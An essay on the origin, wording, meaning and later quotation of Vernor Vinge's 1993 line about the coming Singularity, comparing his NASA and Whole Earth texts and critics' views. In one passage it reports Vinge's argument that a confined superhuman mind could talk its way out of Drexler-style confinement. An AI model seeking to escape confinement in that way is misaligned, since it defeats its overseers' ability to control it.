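# Vernor Vinge's line "We are on the edge of change comparable to the rise of human life ..."

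## The 1993 NASA symposium paper and its exact wording

Vernor Vinge's line "We are on the edge of change comparable to the rise of human life ..." comes from "The Coming Technological Singularity", a March 1993 paper in which he argued that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own. Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University. He presented the paper at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and in that version the sentence began "I argue in this paper that". The magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a revised version that winter without those opening words.

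VISION-21 took place on 30 and 31 March 1993 at the Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, near Cleveland. A volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center ran it. The group had held one earlier symposium, in 1990, on space travel in the next millennium. In *Announcement and CFP*, the call for papers he posted on Usenet, Herb Schilling (1992) promised an event that "fosters speculative concepts in science, technology, and advanced thinking". The organisers wanted keynote speakers who had distinguished themselves in two fields. Besides Vinge, they chose Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had also proposed tethers for moving objects in orbit; Carol Stoker of NASA's Ames center, who was steering a robot under Antarctic ice as practice for Mars; and Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality.

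The paper's thirty-year forecast was Vinge's own, not NASA's, although the agency's name is on the cover. He came as an invited outsider, kept the copyright, and thanked two people for discussing his draft, one at San Diego State and one at Sun Microsystems. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), open with remarks by Marc Millis, an engineer in the volunteer group, on why the group existed. Millis wrote that formal institutions judge projects on firm information, and that a young idea needs "a less rigorous environment" before it has any. The same volume prints a proposal to survey and eventually colonise the Milky Way, a paper on an all-purpose material called "utility fog", and an application of percolation theory to the question of why no aliens have appeared. The catalogue entry for NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) gives the meeting's horizon as the next thousand years.

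### Where the line stands in the paper

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) appears on pages 11 to 22 of the proceedings, and Vinge kept the same text on his university web page. The paper opens with an abstract whose first sentence is "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The abstract then says that the human era will end soon afterwards.

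The line is the second sentence of the first section, "What is The Singularity?", and does not appear in the abstract. Vinge has just called the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the century. In the next sentence, he gives the cause of the coming change as "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence".

The two sentences that people most readily connect appear in different parts of the paper and make different claims. The thirty-year sentence sets a deadline, while the line describes how large the change will be and indicates its timing only through "on the edge" and the "imminent" of the next sentence. Someone could agree with Vinge about the size of the change and think his date is off by decades, or the reverse. Vinge also goes further in the body of the paper than in the abstract. In the abstract, he predicts that the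 *means* to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years. In the body, he writes that he believes the creation itself will happen in that time, and that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

Directly after the line he lists four ways in which it could come about:

- Developers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
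- The interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge gives the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since if one fails, another may succeed. This support is weaker than it looks, because he also says that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware, so they would all stall if hardware did. In comments he added ten years later, he conceded that the fourth depends on hardware too, though indirectly, which means all four routes relied on one strong trend, the steady improvement of computers.

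### The Singularity, von Neumann and Good

Vinge calls the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", and describes it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He took the word from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and did not claim to have coined it. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress. He paraphrased von Neumann as saying that the human race seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. He considered superhuman intellect essential to the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In a 2008 interview that Orban published as *Remembering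 Vernor Vinge*, he again described the Singularity as "making or becoming things that are smarter than humans".

Vinge took the mechanism from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Vinge accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but objected to the assumption that the machine would be docile. He wrote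 that a machine of that kind would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

In much of the rest of the paper, Vinge considered whether anyone could prevent or control the Singularity. He allowed that it might never happen. The philosopher John Searle and the mathematician Roger Penrose had argued against the possibility of thinking machines, and if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also the end of progress. But he thought that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation gives its owner such a large advantage that laws could not stop it.

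He also rejected a proposal by Eric Drexler, the writer on nanotechnology, to confine superhuman devices and use only their results. Vinge argued that a confined mind thinking a million times faster than its captors would have years of its own time to find "helpful advice" that would set it free. He used the term weak superhumanity for a mind like this, which is much faster than a human's but the same in quality, and strong superhumanity for one that also differs in quality.

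In a long section, Vinge then recommends intelligence amplification, which joins people with computers and networks, as probably easier than building a separate AI. His proposals range from human-computer teams at chess tournaments to electrodes in the optic nerve. He admits that he had hoped to find a clearly safer path this way but had not found one. The paper ends with the thought that the new era would be too different to fit the usual frame of good and evil.

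### How the symposium took it

The people in Westlake seem to have taken all this calmly. Tim Sarver-Verhey of the Lewis center took notes at the session called "Interaction with Vernor Vinge", held on the first day. His notes fill less than a page and include no challenge to Vinge's thirty-year prediction. Rob Fisher, a sculptor at Carnegie Mellon, described designing his work with solid-modelling software, which he saw as an example of the partnership between human and machine that Vinge had recommended in his talk. Others asked who would have access to the Internet and whether society would divide over information. Vinge and another participant, Peter Michaels, answered that the general public was already getting access, and gave the Cleveland Freenet as an example.

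The next day's workshop with Moravec, "Pigs in Cyberspace", dealt with the subject much more directly. Millis's notes give the premise that computers and robots would become more intelligent than their makers, which was "predicted to occur 2030-2050", starting in the year Vinge's range ends. Millis identified this with the Singularity Vinge had discussed the day before. This time the audience did argue, though about the consequences. Moravec assumed that the machines would go on competing as living things do and would spread through space at the expense of everyone else. Participants asked why a practically immortal entity beyond human comprehension would keep that instinct. One suggestion was that a collective mind might bog down like a bureaucracy, and another was that such minds might become addicted to pleasures of their own making and ignore the outside world.

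Geoffrey Landis, the technical chairman, then moderated a panel of all four keynote speakers. Asked what purpose machines smarter than people would have, Moravec answered that they would compete against each other. Vinge pointed out that Moravec had not said "competing against us". Moravec replied, "No, we are out of the game."

Landis also questioned the basis of Good's argument, asking how an intelligent being can design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that the word "design" had to be given up. He said nobody could design such a being if that meant understanding it as a carpenter understands a cabinet. But builders of large systems were already letting their tools generate partial solutions, keeping what worked and repeating the process. He said they could in this way create a being they did not understand, as parents do.

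A member of the audience doubted that the panel was talking about intelligence at all. The first adding machine, he or she argued, beat people at one task merely by being fast, and we have no way to recognise or even conceive of a mind greater than ours. Moravec thought that any practical test would settle the matter, since such a machine would beat us in business. Stoker, the only panellist employed by NASA, asked about machines that might put people out of business in fifty years, "is that where we want to be?" Krueger guessed that in the end it "won't upset us too much". Nobody in the transcript disputes Vinge's dates or discusses the comparison with the rise of human life.

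### From the NASA text to the Whole Earth text

The line reached a wider public through Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. In his introduction to *Technological Singularity*, as the magazine version was called, Brand recalled that the idea had haunted him since he read Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. He had asked Vinge for a piece for an issue he was guest-editing. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, which he later revised and sent to Brand. Brand was careful about the forecast, writing that accelerating technology was already distorting institutions and expectations "whether or not" a real break lay ahead. The article ran on page 88 of the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, and the editors followed it on page 96 with "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition" by William H. Calvin.

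Vinge described the two versions as only slightly different. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the Whole Earth version, makes the same case in fewer words, and many of the words cut were qualifications. Moravec also posted this version on his Carnegie Mellon page.

| NASA text | Whole Earth text |
|---|---|
| "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge" | "We are on the edge" |
| "depend in large part on improvements in computer hardware" | "depend on improvements in computer hardware" |
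| "Based largely on this trend, I believe" | "Based on this trend, I believe" |
| "I think it's fair to call this event a singularity" | "It's fair to call this event a singularity" |
| "contradicts some of our most deeply held notions" | "contradicts our most deeply held notions" |
| "Most speculations about superintelligence" | "Many speculations about superintelligence" |
| "the great driving force in evolution" | "a great driving force in evolution" |

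The changes in the last two rows make the text more cautious, so the revision as a whole doesn't show that Vinge had become more certain. It looks like ordinary tightening for a magazine. "I argue in this paper" also had to change because the text was no longer a paper, and elsewhere in the revision "this paper" became "this piece" or "this article". Still, cutting the first six words turns the line from a thesis, which the reader expects Vinge to support with reasons, into a statement of fact about the present. The thirty-year forecast kept its "I believe" in both versions, so in the Whole Earth text Vinge sounds surer of how big the change will be than of when it will come.

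The Whole Earth text has no abstract either, so it lacks the thirty-year sentence. Anyone who prints the line as a bare assertion next to "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means" has therefore combined two different texts.

Reprints have made it easy to mix the two versions. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, uses the Whole Earth wording, again without the abstract, but its source note gives the title of the NASA paper and the symposium in Westlake. The sentence before the line still contains the phrase "this century", although the century had changed by then. Vinge left the line unchanged but added comments between the old paragraphs in 2003, perhaps for an issue on the Singularity that *Whole Earth* was then planning; the novelist Charlie Stross (2002) mentioned in a mailing-list post that the magazine had invited Vinge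 to contribute. In one comment Vinge gives what he had come to think was the strongest argument against the Singularity, that people might build powerful enough hardware but never manage to organise software on that scale.

Ray Kurzweil's website, by contrast, reprints the NASA wording, including "I argue in this paper", under the title *What is the Singularity?*. One online bibliography lists *The coming technological Singularity* with the NASA title but the page numbers of *Whole Earth Review*. Under "Abstract" it gives the opening of the first section, so the line appears where the thirty-year sentence used to be.

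## What Vinge meant by the comparison with the rise of humankind

Vinge used "the rise of human life on Earth" to mean the appearance of humans among the other animals, not the beginning of life billions of years earlier. He returns to the comparison twice in the NASA text. A few paragraphs after the line, he predicts a regime as different from our human past "as we humans are from the lower animals". Later he asks what the world would be like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the Singularity, and answers that he has only analogies to offer: "The rise of humankind." Near the end of the paper, he refers to the origin of life as "the rise of biological life".

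His later remarks agree with this. When Kevin Kelly of *Wired* asked him about the Singularity for the interview *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), Vinge said its nearest parallel was "the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom". In the outline *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he listed several candidates: the printing press, agriculture, fire, the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, and the beginnings of all life on Earth. Next to the rise of humankind he wrote "Perhaps this is the closest analogy". He listed the origin of life separately, without comment. So the line is a smaller claim than a comparison with the origin of life would be, though it still ranks the coming change above agriculture and fire.

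The comparison also puts humans on the losing side, in the position animals held when humankind arose. When Vinge asks how bad the era after the Singularity could be, he mentions physical extinction and then tells readers to think of "the different ways we relate to animals". He imagines minds about as capable as a human's working as parts of larger systems, some of them doing only signal processing. He also recalls a rule he attributed to Good, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", and admits that most of his friends didn't believe it. The 2005 outline gives the closest analogies as a reason to be nervous.

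### The argument from natural selection

Vinge supports the comparison with an argument about how fast different creatures solve problems. It runs in four steps:

1. Animals can adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works. Selection tests variants in the world itself, and the failures die or leave fewer offspring.
2. Humans carry a model of the world in their heads and can ask "what if" before they act. This lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does.
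3. Machines could run such simulations at much higher speeds again.
4. The new minds could create still more capable ones, in still less time. (This is Good's intelligence explosion.)

Suppose a population of animals moves into a colder country. If it depends on selection alone, the animals with thin coats die young, generation after generation, until most of the survivors have thick ones. A person can imagine the winter and make a coat from a hide before the first frost, so people can adapt without anyone freezing. Vinge needs the word "often" in the first step because many animals also learn within a lifetime.

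The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. Humans gained their advantage by changing the method, from trying things in the world to simulating them in their heads. A faster machine would use the same method at a higher speed, and it isn't obvious that this is an equally large step. Also, where the model behind a simulation is missing or wrong, even a very fast thinker has to test ideas in the world, and thinking faster doesn't shorten those tests.

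### Would speed alone be enough?

In Vinge's example of weak superhumanity, a confined mind thinks a million times faster than its captors. One minute for the captors is equivalent to almost two years of thought for the mind, one day to about 2,700 years, and two weeks to about 38,000 years.

That is an enormous advantage, but most of it resembles human history sped up. Such a mind would need less than four days to experience as many years as have passed since the first farmers. It might go very far in mathematics or programming, where it would need little from outside. In biology it would have to wait for cells to grow, and a one-week experiment would last about 19,000 years in its own time.

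Vinge also doubted that a human mind could make use of so many years. He writes in the paper that a mind whose capacity stays the same would, after a few thousand years, look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person". He told Kelly that humans lack the depth to take advantage of a 10,000-year life. If he was right, a single human-quality mind running a million times faster would start repeating itself after a day or two of outside time. This may be why he expected a weakly superhuman entity to "burn out in a few weeks".

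Vinge's best argument against relying on speed is to ask whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would ever reach a human insight, even after "a thousand years of doggy living". At a million times normal speed, those years would take less than nine hours, but the dog would presumably still have no human insights, because people differ from dogs in more than thinking time.

The comparison with the rise of humankind depends on strong superhumanity, a difference in the quality of the mind, and Vinge has much less to say about that. He admits that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like. He expects such minds to communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far above speech or writing, and he imagines them copying and merging pieces of the self, or enlarging and shrinking their self-awareness to suit a problem. He is suggesting how such a mind might be organised, but he doesn't say what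 it could understand that a person couldn't. In an interview with Reason magazine he resorted to another animal comparison, saying that events beyond the Singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

Speed still matters to the argument as a way to reach a higher-quality mind. Vinge allows that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it and then ran it fast. Similarly, a weakly superhuman mind could spend its 38,000 years studying how minds work, and build a better one. But this assumes that a human-quality mind can find the right rewiring given enough time. The argument from natural selection, which is about speed, does not establish that.

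### Two other yardsticks

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, measures big changes in history by how fast the economy grows. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he combined estimates of world population and output going back two million years and found that a few long periods of steady growth, which he called modes, described them reasonably well. In each mode the economy doubles at regular intervals, until a new mode with a much shorter doubling time takes over. He gave rounder figures in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. For the time before humans, he used the growth of the largest animal brains.

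| Mode | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred model | Doubling time, IEEE Spectrum | Speed-up over the previous mode, preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | not given | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years | about 145 times |

The two figures for industry differ because, in the preferred model, the world is still in a slow transition. It has been growing with a doubling time of about 15 years but has not yet reached the full speed of the new mode.

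Hanson estimated that another transition of this kind would make the world economy double every week to every month. Fire, writing and computers did not change the growth rate in this way, so he would remove fire from Vinge's 2005 list. He thought the most likely cause of such a transition was machines that could do most important mental work as well as people, because human time and attention are the one permanent shortage in the economy. These machines would not have to be cleverer than people, so by Hanson's measure a change on the scale of the rise of humankind could happen without strong superhumanity.

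But the same table makes the rise of humankind look less special. The rise of humankind sped up growth about 150-fold, roughly as much as industry did and less than farming did. An AI transition of that size would be as comparable to the invention of farming as to the rise of human life. The evidence for the early rows is also thin. Hanson warned that brain size isn't directly comparable to world output, and he later conceded in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

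In a talk, Vinge (2010) argued that the Singularity would differ in kind from both agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, since "the intelligence of the top players afterwards would be beyond us". A forager could in principle have understood farmers and factory owners, because they were still people. Vinge's argument is good if strong superhumanity is possible, but weak otherwise.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a much smaller comparison, to electricity, in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect profound effects and that "normal" does not mean trivial. They argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, and that habits, organisations and laws change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They think self-improving AI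 would not remove these limits, because the limits are not in the technology itself.

Slow adoption counts against Vinge's schedule of months or days more than against his comparison. The rise of humankind was slow too. By Hanson's figures, our ancestors foraged for about two million years before anyone farmed. Vinge also allowed for a slower transition. In 2005 he distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours, and he found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff.

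More fundamentally, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that biology fixes human ability. They argue that people are special because they master tools, and that AI is one of those tools, so better AI will often make people more capable too. If that continues, there will be no gap between machines and people like the one between people and animals. This argument is close to Vinge's own idea of intelligence amplification. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. The disagreement is over whether to call such a team, once it becomes far more capable, a person with excellent tools or a superhuman entity. The answer depends largely on how much of the thinking the person still does.

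They also limit their claim to the period they describe and say they do not know what will follow it. They compare their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have prepared for an industrial world but not predicted computers. Vinge's comparison could therefore still hold in the more distant future. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *ai is not normal technology*, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The critic thinks the better question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, and answers yes. The dispute continued in May 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

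### The objection to inevitability

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) object more to people's confidence in predicting such a change than to its predicted size. They see the debate over AI as largely a disagreement about history, which technical knowledge can't settle. They trace the confident side to Vinge, who they say relied on three mechanisms in 1993: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and the human desire to get ahead of competitors. They distinguish "strong transformationalism", the belief that such mechanisms make a transformation inevitable, from the weak kind, which holds that they make it likely, and they class Vinge's view as strong.

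The NASA text partly supports them, because Vinge calls the Singularity's arrival "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible. Yet he opens the section on avoiding it with "Well, maybe it won't happen at all". In 2005 he wrote that it was "not at all a sure thing", only the most likely future if there was no catastrophe, and his talk *What if the singularity does not happen* (Vinge, 2007) explored the alternatives. By their own definitions, Vinge's later view belongs in the weak camp.

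Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, must make several unprovable assumptions. One is that intelligence can exist outside biology and that people could recognise it. Vinge can reply that three of his four routes keep human brains in the system. The drawback is that neurons are tens of millions of times slower than transistors. As for recognition, other species have felt the effects of humans without needing a definition of intelligence.

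Another assumption is that history follows the same pattern over very long periods. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends a law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang, while his critic Theodore Modis fits similar data with S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. Fisher and Severini are unconvinced by both. Modis once expected internet use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. This criticism also applies to Hanson, but less to Vinge's comparison, which rests on a mechanism, the speed of solving problems, rather than a curve. Vinge did use the trend in computer hardware to estimate the date. His comparison has only one known precedent, so nobody can check what usually happens when a much more intelligent kind of creature appears.

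They also question whether innovation will keep accelerating, since bottlenecks may appear faster than new ideas. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. The best reply is that this estimate describes human research, while Vinge's argument is about what happens when the researchers are no longer human. Even if progress follows an S-curve, it could level off far above human ability.

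Vinge took the possibility of a bottleneck seriously. In the 2005 outline, he suggested that the effectiveness of software (S) might grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware (H), or S = k log H. Each doubling of H would then add the same fixed amount to S, so a million-fold improvement in hardware, which is about twenty doublings, would produce only twenty equal steps in software. If hardware kept doubling at a steady rate, software would improve linearly, with no runaway.

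Fisher and Severini accept that a case can be made for transformation, especially in its weaker form, but they worry most about what happens when powerful people believe its strong form. A government or company that thinks general AI is inevitable has a strong reason to build it first, and the resulting race helps to make the belief true. This matters for whether anyone has a choice, though arguably not for how large the change would be, since a race can produce only what is technically possible. Vinge thought competition would defeat any ban, while Fisher and Severini think doubt about the outcome gives governments and companies room to decide.

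## How singularity writers and AI-risk introductions quote the line

Many later readers probably met the line without Vinge's surrounding argument. Its most prominent use is in a 2015 blog post by Tim Urban, who writes long explanations for general readers. Urban opens the post with the line, above a drawing of a steeply rising curve. Earlier writers on the Singularity tended to quote other sentences from Vinge's paper.

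### Kurzweil, Broderick and Hutter

Ray Kurzweil's website, which was already publishing writing about the Singularity in 2001, hosts a copy of the paper. Vinge's text there keeps the NASA wording but lacks the abstract, so the line is the second sentence after the introductory note. The note's claim that "the human era will be ended" once people create superhuman AI is adapted from the abstract, but it is narrower than Vinge's own account, in which networks, interfaces or biology might produce the superhuman mind instead. The note also names San Diego State University's mathematics department as the original publisher and doesn't mention NASA.

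Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* quotes other parts of the paper. Its first chapter, online as the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), has a long epigraph from Vinge that starts a few sentences after the line, includes the whole argument from natural selection, and ends with a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Soon afterwards, in a short history of the idea, Kurzweil quotes "entities with greater than human intelligence", from the sentence directly after the line. His readers therefore get the longer form of Vinge's comparison, with the lower animals, and the reasons for it. The epigraph follows the wording of the NASA text, but Kurzweil titles it "The Technological Singularity", which is almost the magazine version's title.

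Kurzweil also shifted the emphasis from superhuman intellect, which Vinge had called the essence of the Singularity, to "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", and he expects people to merge with their machines. He plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer on logarithmic scales, with the age of each event on one axis and the wait until the next on the other. The points lie close to a straight line because the waits keep getting shorter. Cells took two billion years to follow the origin of life, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. The rise of humankind is only a few points among many. But people remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones, so any list of milestones will tend to crowd towards the present. Kurzweil replies that fifteen different lists show the same pattern, but this is weak support if all fifteen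 share the bias.

The Australian writer Damien Broderick named his book *The Spike* after the curve. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001), on Kurzweil's site, quotes Vinge on throwing away all previous rules and on an event that will "loom vaster and vaster", but does not quote the line. Broderick does discuss the new minds, however. He reports a February 1995 talk in which Vinge asked what people would build five months after the first human-level machine, or what the machine itself would build by then. In the same talk, Vinge said that exponential growth in any one technology levels off, and that a long trend is usually a series of such curves, each taking over as another fades.

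Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, opens *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) with Vinge's other famous claim. His epigraph is the thirty-year sentence and the one after it, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended", quoted word for word. This claim suits a paper that examines a prediction better than the "edge of change" line, which mentions neither intelligence nor a date. Hutter doesn't adopt Vinge's deadline of 2023. He traces the optimism of his own day to a belief that a single computer would match a brain's raw computing power in 20 to 30 years, so between 2032 and 2042.

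Hutter's most compelling argument for a singularity is one he quotes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and machines as capable as people take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next two years' work takes them one year, the work after that six months, and so on. These periods add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time the speed would in theory have passed every limit. Hutter thinks physics would stop the process before the speed became infinite. He also warns that if everything in a virtual society sped up equally, its members might notice no explosion of intelligence, while people outside might see only noise. He distinguishes a faster mind from a better one, as Vinge does with weak and strong superhumanity.

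### Tim Urban and the steepening curve

Urban (2015) gave the line a much more visible place in *The AI Revolution*, the first of two posts on the road to superintelligence, published on his blog Wait But Why on 22 January 2015. The line appears as an epigraph after an introductory note, with Vinge's name but no title or date. It lacks the words "I argue in this paper that", but Urban may not have cut them, because the Whole Earth text has the sentence in exactly this form.

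In the Wait But Why post, Urban places a question directly below the line: "What does it feel like to stand here?" His drawing shows a stick figure on a graph of human progress against time, just before the curve turns almost straight up. He then removes everything to the figure's right, because the figure can't see the future, and says that standing there "probably feels pretty normal".

Urban's joke works, but it changes the meaning of "edge". In the next sentence of his paper, Vinge attributes the change to the creation of minds greater than ours. Urban follows the line with a drawing instead, so his readers see progress itself as about to shoot upwards. Vinge did mention accelerating progress in the sentence before the line, but Urban's opening is closer to the ordinary progress von Neumann had in mind than to Vinge's Singularity.

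An exponential curve also has no point that stands out as an "edge". If progress follows P(t) = P₀e^(kt), then P(t + T) = e^(kT) × P(t), so moving T years along the curve only multiplies everything by a constant. If you rescale the vertical axis by that constant, you get the same picture, so someone in 1750 could have drawn the same steep rise just ahead of them.

A curve has an edge if it is about to pass a fixed mark or change how it grows. In Kurzweil's parable, lily pads that keep doubling in number cover less than one percent of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. The last doublings matter because the lake has a fixed size. In Vinge's argument the mark is human intelligence, and once machines pass it they also change how progress grows, as in the series that Hutter quotes. Without such machines, the graph gives no reason to think that 2015 was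 special.

Urban supports the curve with a thought experiment. He brings a man from 1750 to 2015 and supposes that the shock of cars, phones and recorded music might literally kill him. Urban thinks a visitor to 1750 would have to be a hunter-gatherer from about 12,000 BC to be equally shocked. To shock a visitor that much, the hunter-gatherer would have to go back more than 100,000 years and fetch someone who had never encountered fire or language. Urban calls each interval a "Die Progress Unit", and the intervals shrink from more than 100,000 years to almost 14,000 (which he rounds to 12,000) and then to 265. He connects this pattern with what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, the tendency of progress to speed up.

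These are guesses about how imaginary people would react, so they are weaker evidence than Hanson's estimates of economic growth, even though his early estimates are poor. The travellers also have human minds. The man from 1750 could learn to use a phone in an afternoon, and his children could grow up to design one. Vinge's comparison is with animals, which could do neither. Only the oldest of Urban's steps, from a world without language, comes close to the change the line describes.

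Urban's remark about feeling normal is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an uneventful present rules out drastic change. It isn't evidence that such change is coming, since life would feel just as normal if it weren't. Vinge, by contrast, expected people to see "symptoms" beforehand, such as automation taking over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster, although the event itself might still surprise them.

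Later in the post, Urban does get to the new minds, moving from AI that does one task well to AI with general human ability and then to an intelligence explosion. This part of his argument hardly depends on the curve. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made a similar observation that May in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015). He went through Urban's two posts passage by passage but skipped the epigraph. He called the claim of ever faster progress "heavily debated", perhaps true of information technology but perhaps false of energy and transport, and added that most of what Urban wrote didn't depend on that claim. He had more doubts about a very quick jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. He noted that this was still a minority view, and that some learning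 has to wait for slow natural processes, where even a one-second test counts as slow.

### How far the post travelled

The first part had 22,000 shares on social media by the day the second came out, according to *The AI Revolution*, a link post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The person who shared it there predicted that readers would long treat it as "the go-to popular introduction to AI risk". One commenter, who had thought superintelligent AI unlikely, now suspected it was "actually quite likely to happen".

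People who recommended the post picked out different parts of it. The blogger Jason Kottke, in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015), described the intelligence explosion, in which an AI starts at the level of a village idiot, improves itself to Einstein's level and then makes bigger and bigger leaps. Futurist Gerd, in *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy)* (2015), reproduced the graphs and praised them for capturing "the challenges of living in an exponential world".

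The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also recommended the post in June 2015. In *Wait But Why*, on the institute's website, Guan (2015) called the series "a perfect primer for the layperson". Muehlhauser thought that Urban's posts were probably among the most-read introductions since Kurzweil's book. The start-up investor Y Combinator (2018) said that millions of people had read Urban's posts on AI, Elon Musk and the Fermi paradox. That figure is not limited to the AI posts, and we cannot tell how many readers noticed the epigraph.

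BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, recorded Urban's post for a podcast of its course readings. BlueDot's summary starts with the historical analogies and the acceleration of progress, then turns to AI that improves itself. The recording's chapter list begins with "The Far Future—Coming Soon", the post's first heading below Vinge's line and the drawings. There is little sign of a recent revival. A later link to the post on the forum Hacker News, labelled "(2015)", had one point and no comments.

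*Deep Dive*, an essay cross-posted to LessWrong in 2023, quotes the line in the NASA wording, together with the sentences before and after it. It remarks that the paragraph could come from any current social media post, then reveals the date: "Plot twist—this essay is from 1993." The joke depends on the correct date, which other writers have sometimes got wrong.

### Wrong dates and altered words

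Vinge published on the Singularity in both 1983 and 1993, so the two years are easy to confuse. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his university web page, he separately lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the March 1993 paper.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Vinge's *Omni* piece, where he predicted a change as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". It also cites two recent remarks that use the black-hole image. In February 2025 Elon Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and that June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said we were already past it. Both remarks sound like Vinge's line, but his "edge" is not a definite boundary like that of a black hole.

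In the 1983 text, as Fisher and Severini point out, Vinge held that the technical process leading to the Singularity "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". He added the argument from competition only in the 1993 text.

Bariiev (2025), in *The Singularity Warfare*, a paper on military theory, paraphrases the line as a transformation "as profound as the emergence of human life itself". This is close, though "life itself" may suggest the origin of life. Bariiev dates Vinge's essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity", to 1983 in the text and to 1993, the correct year, in a footnote. The wrong date would make Vinge's thirty-year forecast end in 2013 instead of 2023. Bariiev also says that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would become indispensable, whereas Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour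 machines without them.

History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* makes the opposite error, dating the *Omni* piece to January 1993. It also gives the NASA paper's title as "What is the Singularity?", which is the heading of its first section. It quotes the thirty-year sentence correctly but follows it with "Shortly thereafter" where Vinge wrote "Shortly after", which doesn't change the meaning. The wording may come from elsewhere in the paper, where Vinge says that once a machine equals a human, people could build more intelligent ones "shortly thereafter". The entry credits a May 2009 Wikipedia article for part of its account, so the misquotation may be older than the entry.

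The quotation list *All quotes from Vernor Vinge's* on organism.earth, like Urban's epigraph, prints the line without "I argue in this paper that". Whoever made the list apparently cut those six words and capitalised "we", because the neighbouring quotations follow the NASA text. For example, they include the brackets around "and their associated users", which the magazine version lacks. Urban's epigraph has no neighbouring sentences to compare, so it is reasonable to give Urban the benefit of the doubt.

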